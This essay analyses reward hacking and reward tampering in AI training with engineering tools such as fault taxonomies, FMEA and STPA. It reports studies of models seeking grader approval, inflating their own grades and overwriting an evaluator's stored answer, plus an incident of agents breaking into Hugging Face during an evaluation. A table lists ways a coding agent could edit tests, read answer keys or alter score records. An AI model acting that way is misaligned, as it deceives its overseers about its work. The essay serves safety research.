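Language models weaken the argument in one respect. A robot that learns from scratch starts with no concept of reward, so early training can't strengthen one. But a language model learns about reward, and about intelligent machines that pursue it, in pretraining. If reasoning about reward then helps it score well, reinforcement learning can strengthen that habit from the start.

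A clear counterexample to the prediction would meet three conditions:

- The system chooses a higher reward signal over a completed task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks.
- The preference comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, with no instructions to maximise reward and no demonstrations of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the signal itself, for instance by altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

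Even then, the system might only be imitating what it had read about AI. Ruling that out would require further evidence, such as the same result in a model whose training text never mentioned AI.

Redwood Research gives the opposing case. Pursuing reward is a single simple goal that is useful in every training environment, so training has many chances to strengthen it. A schemer earns reward only to protect some long-term goal. This takes an extra step of reasoning that training never requires, so that step may gradually disappear.

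This argument depends on which number the agent pursues. In Redwood Research's clearest case, the agent pursues the reward that the learning algorithm uses, and would overwrite that number even if the tests failed and the logged reward stayed low. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers an agent that raises only the number in the log files. That would not change the reward used in training, so training would not favour this behaviour.

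Redwood Research also proposes a direct test, in which developers honestly offer a model full control of its own training in an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. But the model may not believe the offer, and training against bad results might only make it more suspicious.

### Evidence from 2026

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report the best measurement so far in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour followed, much as one might move the robot's score to a different file. To do this, they trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred one coding style and the user or developer preferred its opposite. The other set reversed the preferences. If the model is reward-seeking, each copy should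 use the style its grader prefers. The documents described only what each party preferred, so they gave the models no examples of pleasing a grader to imitate.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four stages of a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as the run went on. Their preferences changed comparatively little when the documents instead set the user, the developer and a fictional EU law against one another.

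The next experiment used honesty in place of coding style. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a tool it needed to complete the task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

These results come close to meeting the condition about ordinary training, because sensitivity to the grader grew during a real production run. They are less direct evidence about whether the model chooses reward over the task, since the model that broke its promise was completing the task. Højmark and colleagues' summary of the work includes a better example. A user asked a late-stage model for a random odd number, while a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model answered 4, which would earn the reward without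 completing the task, but this is one selected transcript.

The study did not measure whether the models would alter the signal. Some of the o3 models opened their grading scripts, which can reveal how they are graded but doesn't change the grading. The method also doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid modification.

The finding may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect.

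Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, thinks that current models are "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. His main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. He argues that training had surely never rewarded breaking into Hugging Face or taking over the company's internal evaluation cluster, so the agents must have taken these actions in pursuit of a high score. If he is right, the incident comes closer to meeting the condition about influencing the signal than anything in the o3 study. But he is inferring the agents' motive, and one incident can't show a reliable preference across varied tasks.

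### Models that grade themselves

In an experiment first published in November 2025, Africa and Ting used a model's grade for its own answer as its reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news stories in one sentence. The experiment had two self-grading conditions and a control in which the models gave no grades and an external check set the reward.

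They had first proved that if a manipulating action always earns the maximum reward of 1, and honest work earns at most r on average, then manipulation earns at least 1 − r more on average. A model whose honest summaries earn 0.2 on average can gain 0.8 by giving itself full marks.

On summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 when it set its own grade, while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. On film reviews, the grades exceeded accuracy by only about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that the certain reward from a high grade is more attractive when the task is ambiguous. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got about 75% of the problems right.

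Whether this is wireheading depends on the use.

This is a borderline case of tampering with the reward function or signal. The model altered no file, and the designers had given it the job of choosing the number. But the same network is both agent and evaluator, so training that makes the agent more generous to itself also changes the evaluator. This could count as reward-function tampering under Everitt and colleagues' definition if the designers had relied on the model to grade honestly.

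**Any tampering.** Africa and Ting's definition of wireheading clearly includes writing down a higher grade. They call an action task-focused if it affects the observed reward only by changing the state of the task. Writing down a higher grade raises the reward directly, so it isn't task-focused.

The experiment doesn't show that the models want the reward signal. Africa and Ting trained them with REINFORCE, one of the policy-gradient methods that Turner's argument covers. REINFORCE makes high grades more common because high reward followed them, whether or not the model has any idea of reward. A better test would be to tell the trained model that low grades now bring more reward and see whether it switches to low grades.

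A small change in the set-up moves the problem to another part of the reward process. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a toy project in which a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, rated its own answers from 0 to 9. Each answer's rating became its reward, but the reply giving the rating was rewarded only for naming a valid number. Unlike in Africa and Ting's experiment, training therefore did not directly reward the model for giving higher ratings, but it did favour answers that the model would rate highly. The 60 runs produced very different results. In one, the model began to announce "a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10" in the text that it was about to grade.

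## Faults, errors and failures in a reward process

Engineers who study why computers fail have had similar trouble agreeing on terms. In 1980 two professional groups set up a joint committee to define the basic ones, and more than twenty years of revision led to *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). It distinguishes a fault, which is the cause of a malfunction, from an error, which is the wrong state the fault produces, and a failure, which is the bad result a user receives. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) treats this scheme as the foundation of many safety analyses and builds on it to describe failures of trained models.

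### From fault to failure

A system's function is what people intend it to do, and its functional specification is a description of that function. Its service is its behaviour as a user perceives it, and the user can be a person or another system. The taxonomy then defines three terms:

- A failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service, which is service that implements the function.
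- An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure.
- A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error".

The cleaning robot's speck counter cannot tell beige dust from beige carpet, which is a fault. The fault is dormant as long as all the dirt is dark. Beige dust activates it, and the program then holds a count of zero for a dusty floor, which is an error. The program's service fails when it reports a perfect score based on that count. An error doesn't always cause a failure, because a second camera might override the count, or a count from a new photograph might replace it before the program uses it.

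Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* calls the steps of this chain activation, propagation and causation. A fault becomes active and produces an error, the error spreads until it reaches the service's user, and the resulting failure causes a fault in whatever depends on the service. The learning algorithm is a user of the robot's score, so the false score is both a failure of the speck counter and an external fault for the learning algorithm.

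An external fault usually does harm only if an internal fault, called a vulnerability, allows it. A score file that the robot can write to is an example of a vulnerability.

The word "adjudged" makes the choice of fault partly a matter of judgement. In early experiments with the StarCraft II benchmark, agents learned to run out of the area where the learning system controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought well enough to earn them a high reward. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take over. Dharna and colleagues therefore class the case as an exploit of the environment, but say they would have called it reward hacking if the researchers had penalised the takeover instead, even though the agents' behaviour would have been the same. Changing either the boundary or the reward would have removed the advantage of running away, so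 both were causes, and which one is called the fault depends on which one the researchers changed.

Other standards define these terms differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which a fault is the manifestation of an error and an error can be a human action. A programmer's slip is then an error, and the bug it leaves behind is a fault. The 2004 taxonomy also calls the bug a fault, but it uses "error" for the wrong count that the bug produces.

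### When the specification is wrong

Under the 2004 definitions, a service fails if it departs from its specification or if it complies with a specification that does not adequately describe the system's function.

Specification gaming counts as a failure only if a system can fail while meeting its specification. The boat that circled in the CoastRunners lagoon did exactly what its reward specified. It failed only because the researchers wanted it to race, and the failure revealed a fault in the specification.

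*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies the terms fault, error and failure to language-model agents but defines a failure as a violation of the specification. The specification has four parts: a test of the outcome, conditions that must hold, the actions the agent may take, and a budget. If the outcome test requires only that the user's tests pass, a sorting program that recognises just the three lists in those tests does not violate the specification, unless the user foresaw the trick and added a condition forbidding it.

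One advantage of the narrower definition is that two people with the same written specification can usually agree on whether a run violated it. Avizienis and colleagues concede that failures in their sense "can be subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise one only afterwards, from its consequences. For example, if the researchers whose robot arm flipped the Lego block had decided that an upside-down block was good enough, there would have been no failure, and so no fault in the specification to look for.

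Specification faults can be omissions or commissions. The Lego reward omitted a condition about which way up the block should be. The CoastRunners reward rested on the unwarranted assumption that points would reflect progress in the race. Under the taxonomy, such an assumption can be a fault of commission.

A reward function is harder to classify than an ordinary specification. It specifies what the agent should achieve, but it is also a working program that can fail to do what it was meant to do.

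### Minecraft items that no one had crafted

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), OpenAI researchers trained agents to play the video game Minecraft with a simulated mouse and keyboard. A model first learned to imitate people in online videos. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train it to make a diamond pickaxe, which requires a long series of simpler items. The series starts with logs, planks, a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, and continues through stone and iron items. The agent earned a reward for each item it obtained. A crafting table was worth 1, each of the first eight logs 1/8, and a diamond pickaxe 8.

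Dharna and colleagues report a flaw in how the reward function detected these items. A player who clicks on an item in Minecraft's recipe book and closes the inventory before the crafting grid fills can make that item appear in the inventory. The reward function counted the item, even though the trick uses up no materials, the game doesn't count it as crafting, and the player can't use the item.

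| Stage | What happened |
|---|---|
| Dormant fault | The reward detector accepts an item that appears in the inventory as one the agent has obtained. |
| Activation | The agent clicks on the crafting table in the recipe book and closes the inventory too soon. |
| Error in the detector | The detector registers a crafting table that the agent does not have. |
| Failure of the detector | The detector issues a reward for the table. |
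| Error in the agent | The learning algorithm strengthens the trick, which leaves the agent with the wrong policy. |
| Failure of the agent | Without a working table, the agent can't make a wooden pickaxe or anything that depends on one. |

The learning algorithm strengthened an action that had brought reward, as its designers intended. This was enough to pass on a failure that began in the detector, even without a defect in the algorithm itself.

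Even measured by reward, the trick was worse than making a real table. Under the published values, the false table earns 1, while a real one lets the agent go on to obtain items worth another 20, up to an iron pickaxe and not counting diamonds. The CoastRunners exploit outscored ordinary play, but this trick was useful only until the agent learned to do something better.

That may explain why some agents avoided it. The researchers also started reinforcement learning from a version of the model with extra training on the first few minutes of human play. This version did not learn the trick, and it eventually made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes. The researchers hypothesize that it already had a strong tendency to craft basic items properly. The extra training left the fault in the detector, where it stayed dormant, or nearly so. The researchers could have removed the fault by rewarding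 crafted items only when the game recorded that the agent had crafted them.

How much damage the fault did is less certain. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers suspected it was the main reason agents trained directly from the general model failed to learn even what they needed for a pickaxe. But *Video PreTraining (VPT)* reports that such an agent learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces, which requires pickaxes. It got stuck at smelting iron, probably because the general model was so unlikely to try it. The two accounts may concern different training runs. There is good evidence that the trick caused the false reward, but it is still a hypothesis that the false reward caused the agent's final failure.

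Whether the fault was in a specification is also debatable. If the researchers specified that the detector should reward items the agent had obtained, the program failed to implement the specification, but if they specified that it should reward whatever appeared in the inventory, the program correctly implemented a wrong specification. Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming fits more naturally if the program's own rule counts as the specification, though the repair would be the same either way.

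### Eight ways to class a fault

Avizienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, each with two possible values. The last column gives the values for the Minecraft detector, assuming its designers did not know about the trick.

| Viewpoint | Values | Fault in the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of creation | Development or operational | Development |
| System boundary | Internal or external | Internal |
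| Cause | Natural or human-made | Human-made |
| Dimension | Hardware or software | Software |
| Objective | Malicious or nonmalicious | Nonmalicious |
| Intent | Deliberate or nondeliberate | Nondeliberate |
| Capability | Accidental or due to incompetence | Accidental |
| Persistence | Permanent or transient | Permanent |

Eight two-way choices would give 256 combinations, but many are impossible. A fault caused by a cosmic ray, for example, has no objective to classify. The taxonomy sorts 31 likely combinations into three overlapping families: development faults, physical faults (which affect hardware), and interaction faults (which come from outside the system during use).

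The detector's fault has much the same profile as the unchecked buffer, a common security flaw that the taxonomy describes as a development fault that is internal, human-made, nonmalicious, nondeliberate and permanent. The decision to reward points in CoastRunners was a deliberate fault, though still nonmalicious, because the researchers chose the points knowingly but did not foresee the consequence. This difference matters for assigning blame or improving a design process, but it matters less for the repair, since engineers would correct the reward function in either case.

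### Activating a fault and creating one

The phase in which a fault arises is more useful for separating gaming from tampering. An agent games its reward by activating a fault that the developers left in the reward process, and tampers by creating a new fault while that process is operating. Operation includes training because the reward process is already in use by then, even though the agent is still being developed.

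Google DeepMind's FunSearch is an example of creation. In it, a language model writes programs to solve a mathematical problem, and an automatic evaluator runs and scores them. Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues that the system had found where the evaluator stored the correct answer in memory and changed it to one that was easier to match. The system therefore introduced the false answer after the developers had built the evaluator.

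One way to tell the two apart is to score the same behaviour again afterwards. After an agent has used the recipe-book trick a thousand times, the detector still rewards both the trick and honest crafting as it did at the start. But once a program has altered the stored answer, the evaluator may reject a correct program that it would have accepted before.

The robotic gripper that hovered between a camera and an object is harder to classify. It misled the human judges while it was there, but once it moved away, the camera worked as before. An engineer could call this a transient fault that the gripper created, or the activation of an existing fault, the judges' single view of the scene. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that helped the judges estimate depth. This repair fits the second description because it made up for the limits of a single view.

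The four terms do not all mark points on the chain from fault to failure:

- **Specification gaming**, in its narrow sense, is the activation of a development fault, often one in the specification. Writers who count tampering as specification gaming also include the creation of faults.
- **Reward hacking** usually covers both activation and creation. The definition in *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, includes altering the evaluation machinery and exploiting gaps between a task and its checks. The benchmark's audit even counts attempts that something blocked, which need not have led to any failure.
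- **Reward tampering** is the creation of a fault in the reward process during operation.
- **Wireheading** is tampering with some or all of the reward process when writers define it by location. When they define it by the agent's desire for reward, it has no place on the chain.

The chain from fault to error to failure describes what happened to the reward process, which the agent's aim does not determine. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes runs that received credit without meeting the intended requirements. Where there was too little evidence that the agent had deliberately exploited the grading, the paper treats the runs as signs of a weak verifier rather than as reward hacking. The verifier's fault was active in those runs whatever the agent was trying to do. A robot that wants only points, on the other hand, activates no fault if it sweeps the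 floor because that is quicker than exploiting one.

The agent's desire for reward can reasonably be called a fault if the system in question is the agent, because the desire might lie dormant and become active when cheating gets easy. But that fault belongs to a different chain, which leads to the agent's action. The action might then activate an old fault in the reward process, create a new one, or complete the task properly. An engineer who knows only that the agent wants reward therefore doesn't know which part of the reward process to repair.

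### Whether tampering also activates an old fault

One objection to the contrast between activating and creating faults comes from the taxonomy itself. Avizienis and colleagues hold that an external fault can cause an error only if the system already has a vulnerability. FunSearch could alter the stored answer only because the programs it wrote could access the memory that held it. The developers had left that memory accessible, so tampering activates a development fault just as gaming does.

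Tampering also involves another fault. Veríssimo, Neves and colleagues (2004), in *Intrusion-Tolerant Middleware*, similarly treat a computer intrusion as a fault with two causes, an attack and a vulnerability, and list different defences for each. Firewalls and authentication help prevent attacks. Careful design prevents vulnerabilities, and security patches remove them. If an intrusion happens anyway, the system can detect the resulting errors and recover from them. An intrusion can also create further vulnerabilities, for instance by leaving a system file with permissions that favour the attacker.

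For FunSearch, the sequence would be:

1. The developers leave the stored answer where a candidate program can write to it.
2. A candidate program changes the answer.
3. The evaluator compares a program's output with the false answer and gives it an undeserved score.

If the false answer is still in memory, blocking access to it prevents further changes, but the evaluator goes on using the false answer. If the developers restore the correct answer without blocking access, the current scores are right until another program changes it again. A complete repair needs both steps. Repairing the Minecraft detector takes only one, because once it stops accepting false items, nothing else in the reward process is wrong. The agent may still have a bad habit, but further training with a correct reward could remove it.

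The two repairs are independent only after the tampering has happened. If the developers had protected the answer from the start, there would have been no false answer to correct. If the evaluator reloaded the correct answer before every test, it would replace any false answer automatically. In both cases, the developers would have one fault to fix, and tampering would look more like gaming.

A critic could also argue that the false answer is an error rather than a fault, because an error is a wrong state that may lead to a failure. FunSearch would then have the same structure as Minecraft, with an old fault, an error and a failure.

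Both descriptions are legitimate because the taxonomy applies at every level of a system. For the evaluator as a whole, the false answer is an error caused by unprotected memory. For the part of the evaluator that compares outputs with the answer, it is a fault, because the memory has failed to supply the right answer. Since the labels depend on where an engineer draws the system boundary, they can't show whether tampering is a distinct mechanism. Better evidence for a distinction is that tampering can leave the reward process altered, so that it misjudges later behaviour even after the developers fix the original vulnerability.

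### A cause that is neither natural nor human

The taxonomy also divides faults into natural ones, which arise without human participation, and human-made ones, which result from human actions. This division is hard to apply to the change in FunSearch's stored answer. No person decided to change it, but it didn't change through wear or radiation either.

Avizienis and colleagues allow for attackers that aren't people, such as other systems and malicious software. But they describe intruders as malicious and place them in the system's environment. A trained agent, by contrast, is a component that the developers built on purpose, and it can alter its evaluator without anyone intending harm. They also anticipated that some challenges would arise unexpectedly, and their example was HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

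Calling every action of a trained agent human-made, because people trained it, would preserve the existing categories but make the human-made category too broad to be useful. It would put the developer who left the memory unprotected in the same class as the program that changed the answer, although an engineer could intervene on either one. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) sorts faults in real-world agent systems by component, which helps to locate a defect inside an agent. But an agent that tampers also causes a fault in another component, so the classification needs a separate entry for the agent's role in causing that fault.

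The taxonomy needs four changes before it can describe a reward process:

1. The system boundary should go around the reward process, with the agent outside it. The taxonomy already permits this, because it treats every component as a system in its own right. Tampering then counts as an external fault, even though the agent and the evaluator belong to the same product.
2. The phase of a fault should be relative to the reward process, so that anything the agent does in training happens during use.
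3. The possible causes should include the action of a learned agent, as well as nature and people.
4. For the agent's actions, the question of malice should give way to the question of whether the agent improperly altered the reward process. The agent's aim, if anyone knows it, belongs in a separate entry. Intent and competence can still describe the developers.

With these changes, FunSearch's unprotected memory is an internal, human-made development fault, like the one in the Minecraft detector. The false answer is an external operational fault caused by a learned agent.

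Deciding what is improper still takes judgement. Veríssimo and colleagues distinguish theft of privilege, where an intruder gains access rights it should not have, from abuse of privilege, where it misuses operations it is allowed to perform. The agent in Everitt and colleagues' grid world could walk on any tile, including the one that reversed the reward for rocks. It needed no extra access, so a simple check for unauthorised actions would have missed the tampering.

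The boundary of the reward process is hardest to draw when a model grades its own answers, as in Africa and Ting's experiment, because the agent is then part of that process. Those models inflated their grades even without a reward for doing so, so an engineer could say either that training activated an existing fault or that it created a new one. Scoring the same answer again would not show which description is right, because every update to the agent also changes the evaluator.

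## Failure mode and effects analysis applied to reward

The chain from fault to failure helps engineers explain something that has already gone wrong. To look for failures in advance, they often use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team goes through a design part by part and records how each part could fail and what would follow. The general standard is IEC 60812, IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It applies to hardware, software and human procedures, and its steps run roughly as follows:

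1. Divide the item, which can be a product or a process, into elements.
2. State the function of each element and how well it has to perform.
3. List the failure modes, meaning the ways in which each element could fail to perform its function.
4. Note the existing controls that prevent or detect failures.
5. Work out the effects of each failure mode, both locally and on the whole item.
6. Identify the causes.
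7. Judge which failure modes matter most and choose what to do about them.

The car industry has its own handbook, published jointly in 2019 by the trade associations AIAG (American) and VDA (German). Its seven steps involve much the same work, but they begin with planning and end with documentation, as Rowzee (2020) explains in *Understanding AIAG-VDA's FMEA Process and Approach*. Each analysis also covers three levels, linked in what the handbook calls a failure chain. The failure mode belongs to the element under study, its effect appears one level up, and its cause lies one level down.

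### Causes, modes and effects depend on the level

Suppose a company trains a coding agent by rewarding it when its programs pass unit tests, and a language model adds points for readable code. One task is to write a program that sorts lists, but the agent learns to write one that recognises only the three lists in the tests. An engineer could analyse this failure at several levels.

| Element under study | Cause | Failure mode | Effect |
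|---|---|---|---|
| Set of tests | The author tried only three examples. | The tests leave out most kinds of list. | The evaluator passes a program that cannot sort. |
| Evaluator | The tests leave out most kinds of list. | The evaluator passes a program that cannot sort. | The reward process records an undeserved reward. |
| Reward process | The evaluator passes a program that cannot sort. | The reward process records an undeserved reward. | Training strengthens the habit of special-casing tests. |

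The same events appear in all three rows, but each moves one column to the left as the analysis moves up a level. For example, an event that is a failure mode for the tests is a cause of the evaluator's failure. Whether reward hacking is a failure mode therefore depends on which element the analyst is studying.

Published analyses differ on whether reward hacking is a failure mode or a cause. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it as a failure mode of a learning system and suggests looking for a loophole in the reward. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives a sample analysis of an AI system's alignment mechanism, such as training from human feedback. Its failure mode is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and the cause is that training rewards outputs that trick human reviewers. Many researchers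 would call that cause reward hacking. Both entries are reasonable because they concern different elements.

### The coding agent's reward, part by part

An FMEA that analyzes the coding agent's reward process part by part might contain these rows. The last column gives a repair instead of a score.

| Element and function | Failure mode | Cause | Local effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests: tell correct programs from incorrect ones | They pass an incorrect program. | They cover only three inputs. | A program that recognises the three inputs passes. | Test on fresh inputs. |
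| Test files: keep the tests as the developers wrote them | The tests change during a run. | The agent can write to the folder and edits the files. | Any program passes. | Make the folder read-only. |
| Judge: score how readable the code is | It gives unreadable code a high score. | Comments that praise the code sway it. | Flattering comments earn points. | Strip comments before judging, or retrain the judge. |
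| Answer key: hold the expected outputs for the evaluator alone | It discloses them. | The agent can read the file. | A program prints the outputs without computing them. | Move the key to another machine. |
| Score record: carry the score to the learning algorithm | It carries a different number. | The agent can write to the record and does so. | The agent receives the maximum reward. | Block the agent's access to the record. |

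In all five rows, the final effect is that training strengthens a way of getting reward without writing a good program. "Specification gaming" and "reward hacking", as usually defined, both name this final effect, though writers who use "specification gaming" narrowly would exclude the second and fifth rows.

"Reward tampering" describes both a failure mode and its cause. Test files changing during a run is a failure mode that a botched software update could also cause, but it counts as tampering only if the agent made the change.

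Which columns "wireheading" belongs in depends on how a writer defines it. Some writers use it to mean interference with the score record, which combines a failure mode with a cause in the same way. Others use it to mean a desire for reward, which could be a cause in any of the five rows and is also a failure mode of the agent's policy, an element the table doesn't include.

So the four terms belong in more than one column, and a single failure can fit several of them. Similarly, a garage that sorted its jobs into "worn pads", "brakes that don't grip" and "collisions" could put one car in all three categories.

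The column of causes is a better guide to repair. Weak tests, a readable answer key and a judge that rewards flattery all count as specification gaming in the narrow sense, but fixing one does little for the others. Adding tests would not help while the agent can read their answers, and hiding the answers would not stop the judge from rewarding flattery. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly distinguishes exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible tests, manipulating the environment in which code runs, and neglecting unmeasured aspects of quality. It warns against pooling these into one rate of reward hacking, and applies the repair test by asking researchers to report whether the behaviour persists after someone closes the loophole.

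### Severity, occurrence and detection

An FMEA team usually rates each failure mode from 1 to 10 on three scales. Severity measures how bad the effect is. Occurrence measures how often the cause leads to the failure. Detection measures how likely the failure is to escape the existing controls, so a 10 means no control would catch it.

Traditionally the team then multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and works on the highest numbers first. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, gives an example in which two very different faults get the same number. One makes a car unsafe without warning, affects about one vehicle in three, and has a moderately high chance of being caught before production. The other affects only the car's fit and finish, is equally common, and can't be caught at the design stage. Their ratings are 10 × 9 × 4 and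 4 × 9 × 10, so both get 360.

The ratings are ordinal, meaning that they rank failures without measuring the distances between them. *dP-FMEA* (Maisano, Franceschini and Antonelli, 2020) reproduces an occurrence scale that rates a failure 4 if its probability is about 0.01% and 8 if it is about 2%. The rating doubles while the probability rises 200-fold, so multiplying by the rating has no clear meaning.

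The 2019 handbook replaced the product with an action priority. The team looks up its three ratings in a table, which lists the need for action as high, medium or low. Somebody still had to judge how urgent each combination is, but they could do so directly instead of multiplying the ratings. Wheeler had already proposed sorting failures by severity, breaking ties by occurrence and then by detection.

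Richard Harpster, in a comment on Rowzee's article, calls the handbook's whole process "fundamentally flawed". Rowzee's own complaint is narrower but matters more for reward. Rowzee argues that the handbook concentrates on causes inside components, while most design-related causes arise where elements meet. The coding agent, for example, needs to write files to do its job, and the tests have to be stored somewhere. The problem arises when the agent can write to the folder that holds the tests.

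### Ratings that go out of date

Occurrence ratings rely partly on how often a cause has led to failures in the past. This is sensible for a brake pad, which doesn't gain new abilities. But a coding agent's early versions may never open the test folder, which would justify an occurrence rating of 1. If a later version learns to search the file system whenever it gets stuck, that rating is wrong even though nobody has changed the folder. Similarly, the simulated cars blocked the ramp only when their neural networks were larger.

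Measured rates also vary with a model's training and the software it runs in. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a tool-use benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the reward in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a variant with additional reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. It does not conclude that the rate generally rises with scale. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, attributes 24% of GPT-5.5's failures to reward hacking when the model runs in OpenAI's Codex software and 57% when it runs in another program, Terminus. The figure for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code is zero. The *SWE-Marathon* figures are shares of failed runs, not of all runs, but they make it hard to treat occurrence as a property of the tests alone.

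Detection ratings can also become outdated. A control that catches crude cheating may miss a subtler attempt, such as a model adding random noise to copied weights to make them look trained.

One response is to repeat the ratings while the system is running, though this helps only with failures that monitors can detect. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts FMEA to sort the alerts from an AI system that audits documents. Over 220 test runs, fixed rules sent 10,210 less serious findings to automatic tracking and 243 critical ones to people. But the monitors couldn't distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones, because defects in how the system's parts fitted together hid the difference.

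The team also has to worry about failure modes that nobody has listed. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, estimate the chance of meeting one. Let Rₜ be the probability, after t test runs, that the next run will contain a failure of a kind not yet seen. Their procedure chooses a stopping time T such that

P(R_T < ε) ≥ 1 − α.

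For example, with ε = 0.01 and α = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the probability of a new kind of failure is below 1% when testing stops.

This calculation requires a rule for when two failures are of the same kind. Under one rule that Li and colleagues suggest, a failure is new if the existing mitigations would not address it. If the coding agent's developers now test programs on fresh lists, another program that recognises three lists is an old failure, but editing the test files is a new one. Like the repair test, this rule separates failures by what fixes them. Li and colleagues prove that Rₜ never rises as testing continues, but they assume a fixed system and a fixed distribution of tasks. Further training changes the agent, so the developers then need to restart the count.

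### When every part works as built

The main objection to using FMEA here is that specification gaming may involve no broken part. When the CoastRunners boat circled in the lagoon, the game awarded points correctly, the program recorded them correctly, and the learning algorithm learned from them as it should. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) argues that FMEA assumes accidents come from component failures, while many modern accidents come from components that met their requirements. In one of its examples, a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. The device then disabled cars on moving ferries, and the ferry system stopped until tow trucks arrived.

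FMEA can be partly defended against this objection, which depends on how the team describes an element's function. The tests work if their function is to run three checks, but fail if it is to tell correct programs from incorrect ones. A team can use the second description, because IEC 60812 defines the purpose of FMEA in terms of function and the 2019 handbook counts unintended functionality as a type of failure mode.

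But somebody has to think of the right function first. In the table above, the answer key's function is to hold the expected outputs "for the evaluator alone", which is easy to write if you already know that the agent will read the key. A team that didn't know this might have written "hold the expected outputs" and missed the failure.

#### Looking at control instead of components

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed, treats safety as a problem of control. A controller acts on some process, gets feedback from it, and uses a process model, or picture of the process's state, to decide what to do next. The controller can be an algorithm, a person or an organisation, as *From Silos to Systems* (2024) notes. An STPA team works in four steps:

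1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control loops.
3. Look for unsafe control actions. Thomas (2013) lists four kinds: a necessary action is missing, an unsafe one occurs, an action comes too early or too late, or it stops too soon or lasts too long.
4. Work out the scenarios that could produce each unsafe action.

The Mars Polar Lander shows how this can happen when no part is broken. Its software was meant to shut down the descent engines on touchdown. Sensors in the legs produced a false touchdown signal when the legs unfolded, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers could have expected the false signal but had not included it in the software requirements. In STPA terms, false feedback gave the controller a wrong process model, which led to an unsafe action.

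For the coding agent, the learning algorithm is the controller, the agent is the controlled process and the score is the feedback. The process model is the assumption that a high score means a good program. The unsafe control action is strengthening behaviour that produced a bad program, and each row of the FMEA table becomes a scenario that could lead to that action. The team can find the weak tests by asking how the feedback could cause the algorithm to strengthen the wrong behaviour, without having to decide whether the tests are broken.

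The lander's legs gained nothing by producing a false signal, but training changes the agent in whatever direction raises the score, so a behaviour that reliably produces false feedback tends to become more common. An STPA of a reward process therefore has to treat the controlled process as something that may learn to influence its own feedback.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more. They are also STPA's leading advocates, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, give another reason to prefer STPA for reinforcement learning. FMEA relies on dividing a system into modules, and a learned policy has no obvious modules. Senczyszyn and colleagues instead divided a delivery drone's mission into phases, such as avoiding obstacles and landing,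 and proposed testing each phase with disturbances like wind and sensor noise. In their method, the hazards identified are then used to change training, for example by adding a penalty for landing too fast.

This objection is weaker for the reward process than for the agent, because test files, permissions and score records are ordinary modules, although the language-model judge is not. A penalty for fast landings is another proxy reward, so it would need its own analysis.

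#### Insufficient specifications

Car engineers faced the same problem with driver-assistance systems, which can cause a crash while working as designed. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, covers hazards from malfunctions, while ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers those from functions that are inadequate even when nothing malfunctions.

It distinguishes two kinds of inadequacy. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly an incomplete one, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do, such as a camera's poor performance in low sun. Either one causes trouble only under a triggering condition, a particular feature of a driving situation. This resembles the activation of a dormant fault, but the engineer doesn't have to call the design faulty.

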